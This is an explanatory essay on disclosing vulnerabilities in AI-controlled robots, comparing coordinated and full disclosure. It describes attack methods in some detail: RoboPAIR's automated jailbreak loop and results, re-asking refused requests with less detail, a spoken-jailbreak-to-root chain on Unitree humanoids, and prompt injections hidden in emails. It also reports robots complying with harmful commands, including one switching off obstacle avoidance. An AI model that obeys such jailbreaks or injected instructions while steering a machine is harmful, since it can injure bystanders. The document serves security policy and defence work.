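# Disclosing attacks that make AI systems physically dangerous

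## How AI-controlled machines are attacked, and what a finder can reveal

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. In recent years manufacturers have connected such machines to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so that people can direct them in ordinary speech. Security researchers have since shown that an outsider can make some of these machines walk into people, throw punches or secretly film a room. Anyone who finds a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use, must decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. This decision is usually called vulnerability disclosure.

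Software security researchers have long had to choose between disclosing a weakness privately and disclosing it publicly. If they warn only the manufacturer, it can fix the weakness before criminals learn of it, but it may do nothing. A public warning lets owners protect themselves but may also alert attackers. With robots, an attack can physically injure people, and more parties are involved, because one company often makes the body, another makes the model that directs it, and a third organisation operates the machine.

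### Who can change what

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides an embodied AI system by function into perception, reasoning, planning and control, and the physical surroundings. For disclosure, dividing the machine by who can alter each part is more useful. In the table, "vendor" means the company that makes the model, robot or other product, and "operator" means the organisation or person who runs the machine.

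| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Interprets words and images and decides what to do | The model's vendor; anyone with a copy, if the vendor has published the model |
| Robot application | Gives the model its standing instructions and the list of commands it may issue | The robot's vendor, or whoever connected the model to the robot |
| Firmware and cloud service | Runs the onboard software, radio links, user accounts and updates | The robot's vendor |
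| Physical safety controls | Limit speed, force and reach; avoid obstacles; stop the machine in an emergency | The robot's vendor by design, the operator through settings and site layout |
| Operator | Chooses where the machine works, who may instruct it and what it connects to | The operator |

The model and the robot often come from different companies. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership to put Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoids, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* lists Apptronik and Agile Robots among Google's other hardware partners. If such a humanoid obeys a harmful request, Google can retrain the model and the robot maker can limit what the model can make the robot do. A finder who reports the problem to only one of them may prompt only one of these fixes.

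The same vendor usually controls a robot's firmware, the software stored on the robot itself, and its cloud service, but can fix the cloud service faster. CIIRC CTU's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* notes that remote monitoring and updates over the internet are now standard for humanoids. A vendor can fix its own servers for every customer at once, but a firmware fix still has to reach each robot. In July 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fixed a vulnerability in the cloud service for its G1 humanoid. In late August, owners still had no confirmed firmware release that fixed two related flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

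The upper rows of the table are less distinct in newer designs. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands, without a separate planning program. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that recent models of this type build on open-source language models and inherit their known weaknesses along with their abilities.

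Some dangers don't belong to any single row of the table. Ma and colleagues argue that a plan can make sense as language and still injure someone, because reasoning in words leaves out force, friction and timing. Each vendor might then truthfully respond to a report by saying that its component worked as designed.

### Attacks on the model, on the robot's software, and on both

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, sees or hears, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the person giving the robot its orders, but a prompt injection can come from a stranger's email, in which case the user is a victim.

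Attackers can exploit conventional software vulnerabilities without attacking the AI model, and an attacker who takes over a machine's firmware can bypass the model and its training altogether. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found ten flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, its phone app and its cloud service, including encryption keys written into the software, a fixed password, and firmware that anyone with access to a development port could copy and alter. One flaw was in the language model, which applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages, but Huang and colleagues concluded that the main risks lay in the infrastructure around the model. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports critical vulnerabilities in Unitree's G1 humanoid, alongside some sophisticated defences.

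Attackers can also combine the two kinds of weakness. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, researchers at the security firm Darknavy, demonstrated this on 28 December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit* (2025), the official record of their talk, a single spoken or typed sentence could jailbreak the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid. The agent then ran commands on the robot's own computer with full administrator rights. A separate flaw in Unitree's cloud management service extended the attack to any internet-connected G1, including its camera and loudspeaker.

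The finder of a chain like this can usefully report it to several parties. The model's vendor could train the model to resist the sentence. Unitree could stop the agent from running system commands, which would make the jailbreak far less useful, or it could repair the cloud service, which would limit the attack to nearby robots.

The same team found that the radio link between the G1 and its hand-held controller had no encryption and very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers used the link to steer a robot that was not theirs. heise online's *39C3* reports Unitree's response that only the next generation of hardware can fix the flaw. According to the researchers, Unitree had already sold more than 50,000 of these robots. The researchers also altered the firmware of a G1 so that it punched a test dummy when it heard a code word. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes,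 Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how, earlier that month, Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and sent it towards a reporter with its fist swinging. Unitree did not set up a security department until the second half of that year.

### RoboPAIR

The first published jailbreaks of a commercial robot came from the University of Pennsylvania in October 2024. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. One language model proposes a request and the robot's model answers it. Two other models score the answer, one for harmfulness and the other for whether the robot could execute it. The first model receives the scores and can make up to ten attempts. PAIR, an older program for attacking chatbots, works in much the same way but doesn't check whether the robot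 could execute the answer, and it often produced stories or commands that no robot could carry out.

The team tested three systems. Dolphins is a self-driving language model from NVIDIA that anyone can download. The Jackal is a wheeled research vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner in these tests. The Go2 is a robot dog sold to the public, and it took voice commands through what appeared to be OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system and ran every method five times per task.

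| Successes out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same request, repeated with less detail | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Hand-written jailbreak template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The standard for a successful attack differed between machines. Dolphins only produced plans, such as driving into pedestrians or off a bridge, and no vehicle moved. The Jackal searched its map of a laboratory for the place where a bomb would do the most harm, and it accepted an instruction to block an emergency exit. On the Go2, a trial counted as a success only if the robot physically performed the action, such as entering a forbidden zone or walking into a person.

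The two robots also differed in how much the model could control. The Jackal's planner could not adjust the sensors or bypass the fixed list of commands. The Go2's list included a switch for obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got the robot to turn it off. Unitree had given control of a physical safety feature to the model, the component an attacker could most easily manipulate.

The attack succeeded in all 35 trials, which shows how easy it was on tasks the team chose but gives little indication of how often attackers would succeed elsewhere. The second row of the table may matter most for disclosure. Repeating a refused request without the incriminating detail worked almost as well as RoboPAIR, so keeping the program secret would have done little to protect these three systems. Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether automated methods like theirs are even necessary.

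Before publication, the team sent its findings and a draft of the paper to leading AI companies and to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree. The team's disclosure statement gives no dates and mentions no repair. The university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), described work with the companies as ongoing. The paper included an outline of the algorithm, examples of successful prompts with the machines' replies, and a translation of the hidden instructions that Unitree gives the Go2's model. Robey added in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that the code would soon be open source.

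The researchers gave three reasons for publishing. They judged the machines too limited to cause a catastrophe, and judged that an attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2. They wanted people to understand the weakness before robots became more capable. They also expected published attacks to lead to better defences, as published attacks on chatbots had.

That last reason is in some tension with another part of the paper. Chatbot defences learn from collections of harmful requests, whereas a command to a robot may be harmful only because of what is in front of the robot. Robey and colleagues accept that chatbot filters may therefore not work on robots. They also doubt that either vendor is well placed to retrain the model. The model's maker may see no reason to retrain it for one kind of robot, and most robot companies rent the model over the internet and may lack the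 means to retrain it themselves.

### Models and robots in late 2026

RoboPAIR's targets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and general-purpose models have become much better at directing machines. They can now operate a robot arm from camera images without any training on that arm. Artificial Analysis (2026) has introduced a test that gives language models control of a simulated G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Performance still depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a Google model that can organise a task across more than one robot.

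Safeguards against harmful requests are weaker when a model controls a robot than when it answers in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% of harmful requests made in text, but only 18% to 25% when the same models controlled a robot, depending on the method of control. In 612 trials with a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of the time. GPT-6 Sol, which had refused 76% of the text requests, did not refuse in any of its physical trials.

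Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, connected three GPT-6 models to a simulated robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and set 36 tasks. They saw no refusals, and between 72% and 94% of the tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its settings. Many tasks involved a well-meaning user who had overlooked a danger, so the overall figure measures carelessness as well as susceptibility to attack. Prompt injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, which works out to nine or ten out of eleven. The instructions were hidden in emails, forged vendor updates and messages from the software that drives the arm. The team also ran five tasks, none of them an injection, once each on a real arm, and all five ended in the harmful result.

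These results weaken two of the assumptions behind the 2024 decision to publish. Current models need far less help to carry out a physical task, and someone who plants instructions in an email never has to go near the robot. The results also change what a finder can keep secret. If a model carries out a harmful request as soon as it controls a robot arm, the finder has no special prompt to withhold, because the finding is only that the safeguard is missing.

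### The parts of a disclosure

A finding has six parts. The finder can release some and withhold others, and can release each part to different people at different times.

- That a flaw exists. A bare announcement puts pressure on the vendor and tells attackers that a search would pay.
- Which products it affects. The public record of the Bluetooth flaw found in Unitree robots in 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, names the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 and explains that they share firmware. Owners can check such a list, and so can someone looking for targets. The finders of an earlier flaw in Unitree's Go1 went further and said that robot dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point, as Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports.
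- How to reduce the risk, for instance by taking the robot off the network or keeping people out of its reach. Specific advice can give the flaw away: an instruction to switch off Bluetooth shows an attacker where to look.
- The method, meaning an explanation of how the attack works that a skilled reader could build on.
- Working code. An exploit is code or a procedure that puts a vulnerability to use, and a proof of concept is an exploit made to show that the vulnerability is real. It lets a vendor confirm the report quickly. It also saves an attacker the work.
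- The harmful outputs. With a chatbot these can be the most dangerous part, since the text may itself be a set of instructions for causing harm. With a robot they are usually a film of a machine misbehaving, which teaches a viewer little about how to repeat it.

Describing a method and releasing working code are clearly different for conventional software flaws, where turning a description into an exploit can take days of skilled work, but they are nearly the same for jailbreaks. RoboPAIR's prompts are in plain language because many robots accept only speech, so anyone who can read a published example aloud can try it. Robey and colleagues had in effect released working exploits when they printed examples, before they released any code.

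Four terms describe the main ways of dividing these parts between recipients. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means first telling those who can fix a vulnerability, then telling the public after a fix or an agreed deadline. According to Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025), the finders of the 2025 Bluetooth flaw tried this kind of private approach before going public. An embargo is the period in which chosen recipients know the details and the public does not. Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Managed access means giving sensitive details only to vetted people, on stated terms. OpenAI has a related arrangement for what its models may do. At its launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced plans to open up more of this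 work to defenders through a programme named Daybreak.

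## The case for coordinated disclosure with a deadline

Most organisations that handle software flaws recommend some version of coordinated disclosure with a deadline. If the vendor has not fixed the flaw by then, the finder publishes anyway.

Supporters point out that users can rarely repair a flaw in someone else's product, so publicizing it before a remedy exists can help attackers more than anyone else. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives this as the main reason for coordinating. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. But supporters also distrust secrecy with no end date, because attackers may find the same flaw independently and a vendor under no pressure may never fix it.

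### From private report to public advisory

A typical case has seven steps.

1. Report. The finder sends the vendor a description of the flaw, usually with a small proof of concept. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and four partner bodies advise vendors on how to prepare. They recommend publishing clear contact details, considering anonymous reports, and promising not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules in good faith.
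2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report. CISA suggests a limit of two to three business days and a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally reveal it.
3. Validation. The vendor's analysts check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. They should not assume that customers have already taken the recommended precautions. With a robot, for instance, they should not count on every operator keeping people out of its reach.
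4. Fix. Developers write and test a patch, or find another remedy such as a change of settings. They let the finder check it, and they look for other flaws of the same kind.
5. Multi-vendor coordination. If several companies' products share the flaw, each company needs time to fix its own, and one that publishes early exposes the others' customers. Six organisations that all write to each other directly have 15 separate conversations to keep in step, so a coordinator often takes over. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as the number of parties and the length of the embargo grow.
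6. Advisory. The vendor announces which products the flaw affects, how serious it is and what customers should do. It also obtains a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a vulnerability. CISA discourages "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install them.
7. Publication. The finder publishes a technical account, and operators install the fix. Many machines are still unpatched at this point.

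CERT/CC advises everyone involved to keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until they have nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

A finder who attacks a robot through its language model may have to go through the first four steps with two companies at once, and the companies may finish at very different times. A flaw like the one in the G1's radio link, which Unitree says only new hardware can fix, may never get past the fourth step on existing machines.

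### A compromise over who sets the date

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, had just disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CERT/CC gave people who found vulnerabilities somewhere to report them, and it warned vendors privately.

The arrangement did not specify what should happen when a vendor failed to act. Some researchers lost patience and published everything at once, and some vendors responded with legal threats. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default of 45 days, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. Researchers who accepted such terms agreed to delay publication, in exchange for a date that vendors did not control. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026)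 calls the result "a hard-won compromise" and stresses that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

International standards later formalised much of this practice. ISO/IEC 29147, now in its 2018 edition, covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what the vendor does between those two steps, and CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from it. The older institutions are also starting to handle flaws that AI systems discover. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, CISA's new Gold Eagle programme checks reports of such flaws, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC.

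Supporters disagree about how firm the deadline should be. CISA and its partners allow the vendor and researcher to adjust it together, but add that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, sets the same deadline for everyone and almost never moves it.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google Project Zero (2019) sets out its disclosure rule in a public FAQ, last updated in July 2025. The vendor has 90 days to give users a fix. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the update. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. It can extend the deadline by up to 14 days if the vendor commits to releasing a fix in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

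When a vendor says it will not fix a reported flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. The team reasons that if the vendor is right and the flaw is harmless, there is nothing to keep secret.

Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes in that period took over six months, and some never came. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this older arrangement, while CERT/CC and most others also use it for disclosure with a deadline.) These are the results since February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available.

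| Outcome, February 2015 to July 2025 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Google's Project Zero has made an exception to its disclosure deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors. Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware as to software, but it accepts that older designs and processes can make it very difficult to fix hardware in time.

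The table shows that vendors usually meet the deadline, but not how many would have been as quick without one. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but vendors had other reasons to improve during those years. Some of the speed may also have come from delaying fixes for bugs reported by other finders. Project Zero says it understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, which is partly why it wants other researchers to set deadlines too.

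In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), announcing the change, explained that a supplier may finish a fix long before the companies that build on its component pass it on to their customers. Those companies can learn from an early notice that they should ask for the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with deadlines of 28 January 2027.

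Robot makers are in much the same position as the companies Willis had in mind, since many depend on another company's model, chips or operating system. A notice about one of those components could prompt a robot maker to prepare an update or warn operators.

Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details and everyone already expects complex software to have flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported "mixed feelings" in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Willis's argument works well for something as large as Apple's macOS frameworks, but it is weaker for a small product with few ways in, such as a robot's hand-held controller, where an attacker could work out most of what to search from the name alone.

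### Why a vendor without a deadline patches late

The economic argument for deadlines does not depend on vendors being careless. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a choice by two parties. A public-interest body such as CERT/CC first chooses a protected period, T, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor then chooses the day, τ, on which it will release a patch. A simplified version of the model has four other terms:

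- C(τ) is what the patch costs the vendor. A faster patch costs more, because the vendor has to pull staff off other work, so C falls as τ gets later.
- F(t) is the probability that attackers have found the flaw on their own by day t.
- L(τ, T) is the total loss that users can expect before the patch arrives. Losses begin when attackers learn of the flaw, either by finding it or by reading about it on day T.
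- λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears itself, for example through lost sales. It lies between 0 and 1.

The vendor picks the date that minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T), while the best date for society minimises C(τ) + L(τ, T). Both sums include the full cost of hurrying, but the vendor's includes only part of the cost of waiting, so the vendor tends to choose a later date than is best for society.

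Some invented numbers show how a deadline changes that choice. Suppose that users lose $100,000 a day once attackers know of a flaw, and that the vendor bears a fifth of that loss. There is a 15% chance that attackers will have found the flaw themselves by day 90. The vendor saves $10,000 in development costs for each extra day it takes.

| On day 90 | Users' expected loss from one more day | Vendor's share |
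|---|---|---|
| The flaw is still secret | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| The flaw is public | $100,000 | $20,000 |

While the flaw is secret, another day of delay costs users $15,000 and saves the vendor only $10,000, so society would be better off if the patch were already out. But the vendor itself loses only $3,000 by waiting, which leaves it $7,000 ahead. If it knows the flaw will become public on day 90, it will have the patch ready by then, because waiting any longer would cost it $20,000 to save $10,000.

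In this example the vendor would have no reason to finish before day 90 either. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model, where the patch sometimes arrives exactly when the protected period ends. Users then benefit from the threat of publication without an unpatched flaw being published. The public body can therefore get the patch sooner by shortening the period.

A disclosure deadline can also be too short. If rushing a patch would cost the vendor $30,000 a day, the vendor would rather bear its $20,000 share of users' losses and miss the deadline. Users' expected losses would then rise from $15,000 to $100,000 a day. They would also rise if the vendor could not produce a fix in time. The right deadline therefore depends on how fast a vendor can produce a patch, and a period that suits a web browser may not suit a robot's firmware.

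Arora and colleagues extended the model in two ways that matter for machines. They found that giving a vendor more time does not always lead to a better patch. They also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, as an operator can by taking a robot off the network. This favours a shorter period before publication, because these users can act once the flaw is public, but users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off.

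The model depends on publication being harmful, because that harm is what the vendor is trying to avoid. Google Project Zero, however, argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to attackers, because its reports usually describe only one of the flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. If that is right, vendors may be responding mainly to the embarrassment of missing a deadline.

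Project Zero's reassurance does not apply to jailbreaks, because a published prompt can be a complete attack that anyone can copy, as some of the examples in the RoboPAIR paper were. Publishing the prompt itself after a missed deadline could therefore do immediate harm.

### Evidence on patch times

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, studied when real vendors released patches. They combined records from CERT/CC with those from SecurityFocus, which ran a public vulnerability database. Some flaws had become public before the vendor had a patch and others had not, so they could estimate how publication changed the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment.

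Publication made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a flaw on any given day. If the daily chance were 1% for a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. With a daily chance of 2.5%, half would be patched in about four weeks.

Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors in general responded faster to severe flaws. They were slower when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw, which suggests that it matters who applies the pressure. A second set of public data gave consistent results.

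The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work by threatening publication. Project Zero's record is better evidence about threats, although it lacks a comparison group. Together they make a good case that vendors of conventional software respond to disclosure. But both concern products that vendors could normally patch, so they offer little guidance on flaws that no one yet knows how to remove.

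### Extending the approach to jailbreaks

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, want AI developers to adopt the same compromise. They argue that someone who finds a jailbreak today often has no proper channel for reporting it, or has to sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date, and that developers grade the severity of reports by unpublished rules. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

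Under the economic model, the problem may be worse for jailbreaks than for ordinary software. A software flaw usually harms the vendor's own customers, who can switch to another vendor. With a jailbreak, the attacker is often the customer, and the victim may have no relationship with the vendor, like a pedestrian hit by a hijacked robot. The vendor could then bear very little of the loss unless a court holds it liable.

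Liability may discourage developers from acknowledging reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to make four changes now:

- Narrower non-disclosure agreements. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments, and other developers whose models have the same weakness.
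- Public severity rubrics. Developers would publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, a finder could appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and the company would include it in published statistics.
- Year-round channels. Developers would accept reports at any time and on many kinds of harm, instead of running one- or two-month contests on narrow topics.
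- Sharing between developers. Companies would regularly exchange jailbreak data and defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much its members use it.

Project Zero publishes technical details and often proof-of-concept code once users have had time to install a patch. Under the first proposal, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead keep the full prompts confidential even after a fix. This makes sense when one prompt can work on several companies' models and only some of those companies have blocked it. But outsiders would have to take more on trust, since they could not use the original prompt to check whether the fix works.

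In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would check finders' identities, accept their reports year-round and grade every report by one standard. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for a fix. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how long each developer took. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to route AI flaws to CERT/CC, is an early step toward this.

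Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects several robots may know which robots respond to the prompt but not whose models run inside them. A single clearinghouse that had this information could pass one report to all the developers. Robot makers would have to take part as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about model developers and about chemical, biological and cyber threats, so they do not deal with this.

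The proposal also sets no length for the embargo, though it mentions that earlier practice allowed "a few months", and it doesn't specify what the clearinghouse should do if a developer has no fix when the time runs out. Developers would help write the grading standard and pay the rewards, and nothing would oblige them to join. Project Zero can set its own terms because it does not need the vendor's agreement to publish. A clearinghouse that depended on developers for money and cooperation would find it harder to enforce a deadline.

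### Google's objection

Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems from the dedicated reward programme for security flaws in its AI products that it launched in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. The company called such programmes the wrong format for "content-related issues" and asked people to report them through the feedback tools in its products. It also argued, in a statement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, that fixing these issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

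Coordinated disclosure assumes that a report leads to a fix. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but a jailbreak may be one of a great many inputs that produce the same behaviour, and blocking it may leave the others working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves report some evidence for this. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

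Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a single report can help block many more prompts than the one it contains, and hundreds of working prompts may reflect far fewer underlying problems. They also tried two of Google's feedback tools. A thumbs-down button offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but no acknowledgement or way to track the report. A form for reporting illegal content carried a notice that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to explain how the jailbreak worked.

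Google's wording fits robots especially badly. If hidden instructions make a robot arm drop a load on someone, the harm comes from the arm's movement, so it isn't a content problem. The attacks that SecurityWeek lists as eligible for a reward involve accounts, data, phishing and service interruptions, but not a machine's physical behaviour.

If Google is right that fixes take a long time, a 90-day deadline would often pass before a fix was ready. That is a serious argument against copying Project Zero's timetable for jailbreaks, but a much weaker one against giving finders a proper channel for reporting them. A developer can acknowledge a report, assess it and alert other companies before it knows how to fix the model. A robot maker that receives such an alert could remove the switch for obstacle avoidance from the model's list of commands while the model's developer is still working on a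 fix.

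## The case for publishing promptly and in full

Some researchers would skip the private phase and publish the full details, so that the vendor, the machine's owners and any attackers can learn of the flaw on the same day.

Supporters argue that silence benefits the vendor, which can go on selling the product, while owners keep using a machine that may be unsafe and take no precautions because they don't know they need any. Secrecy protects these owners only if no attacker has found the flaw, and the finder has no way to check that. A finder who stays quiet therefore takes a risk on behalf of people who had no say in it.

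An owner's right to know about a security flaw matters more when the product can walk around a room and film people. Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, came with a remote-access service that the company had not told owners about. Axios reported that anyone who found a public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who exposed the service, argued that installing it without telling users was bad practice whether or not anyone had abused it. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, said that Americans "have a right to know" about any Chinese Communist Party access to their private spaces. The researchers had not shown any such access, and they could not say whether the backdoor was deliberate. Their complaint was narrower and is hard to dispute, because owners can't decide whether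 to accept a risk they haven't been told about.

### From Kerckhoffs's principle to public mailing lists

The ideas behind this position predate computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should cause its users no trouble even if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used". Both rejected what engineers now call security by obscurity, or relying on secrecy about how a system works to keep attackers out.

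Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to work out how the system operates. But they object to relying on secrecy. A vendor that does so may have no other protection when the secret gets out, and until then it loses the help of outsiders who would have spotted its mistakes.

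In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found flaws shared them through email lists and online newsletters such as Bugtraq. A later list was called Full Disclosure. Hall and colleagues give two reasons to publish attacks. A flaw exists whether or not anyone describes it, so keeping quiet about it leaves it in place for the next person who looks. Designers of other products can also learn from published attacks what to avoid.

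However, Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't lead directly to full disclosure. Kerckhoffs was advising people who design systems, not people who find a flaw in a system that already fails his test and that thousands of people are using. Until someone repairs that system, secrecy may be the only protection its users have. Hall and colleagues themselves report that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages to immediate publication. They also repeat Schneier's warning that open code is only safer if people study it and developers promptly fix what they find. With a robot, those fixes usually depend on a single company.

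### The 2025 Unitree exploit

On 14 April 2025 Makris found a flaw in the way Unitree's newer robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Another researcher, Konstantin Severov, had a working exploit by 25 April. It gave an attacker complete control of any Go2, B2, G1 or H1 within Bluetooth range, and a hijacked robot could pass the attack on to others nearby. The robots depended on secrecy in the way Kerckhoffs had warned against, because they all used the same built-in encryption keys and anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them against the rest.

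Makris and Finisterre (2025), who found the flaw, cover the dates up to publication in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*. The company's statement comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), and the final check comes from the advisory behind NVD's entry for the flaw.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | The researchers contact Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and 13 email addresses, including sales and human resources |
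| 28–29 May | Unitree creates an email address for security reports |
| 26 June | Unitree apologises for its late reply and asks for more time |
| 20 July | Unitree says that fixes could take "quarters or years" |
| 25 July | Unitree launches a new robot; the researchers hear nothing more |
| 20 September | The researchers publish a full analysis and working code |
| 29 September | Unitree says that it has completed most of the fixes and will release them soon |
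| 7 October | The advisory's authors confirm that recent updates do not fix the flaw |

Makris and Finisterre published 129 days after first contact with Unitree, 39 days later than Project Zero allows. Before that, in July, Makris posted the encryption keys on X, and the researchers say Unitree took no interest.

Unitree may have a partial defense, even on the researchers' own account. They offered to demonstrate the flaw in person and asked to borrow a robot, and Unitree refused both. But they list no date on which they handed over the technical details, and they describe the talks as a negotiation over the terms of disclosure. Unitree may have given its estimate of "quarters or years" without having seen the flaw in full. In coordinated disclosure, the countdown to publication usually starts when the vendor receives a full report.

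The researchers also tried to warn an operator, Nottinghamshire Police in the English Midlands, which was testing a Go2. According to the BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*, the force's firearms training team was to spend three months finding out whether the dog could go into dangerous situations in place of officers, and then report to the Home Office. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre would have given the police the details before going public, "but they ignored us". The force may simply have had nobody responsible for reading such messages. It missed its chance of an early warning, and after 20 September anyone could download the means to take over its robot.

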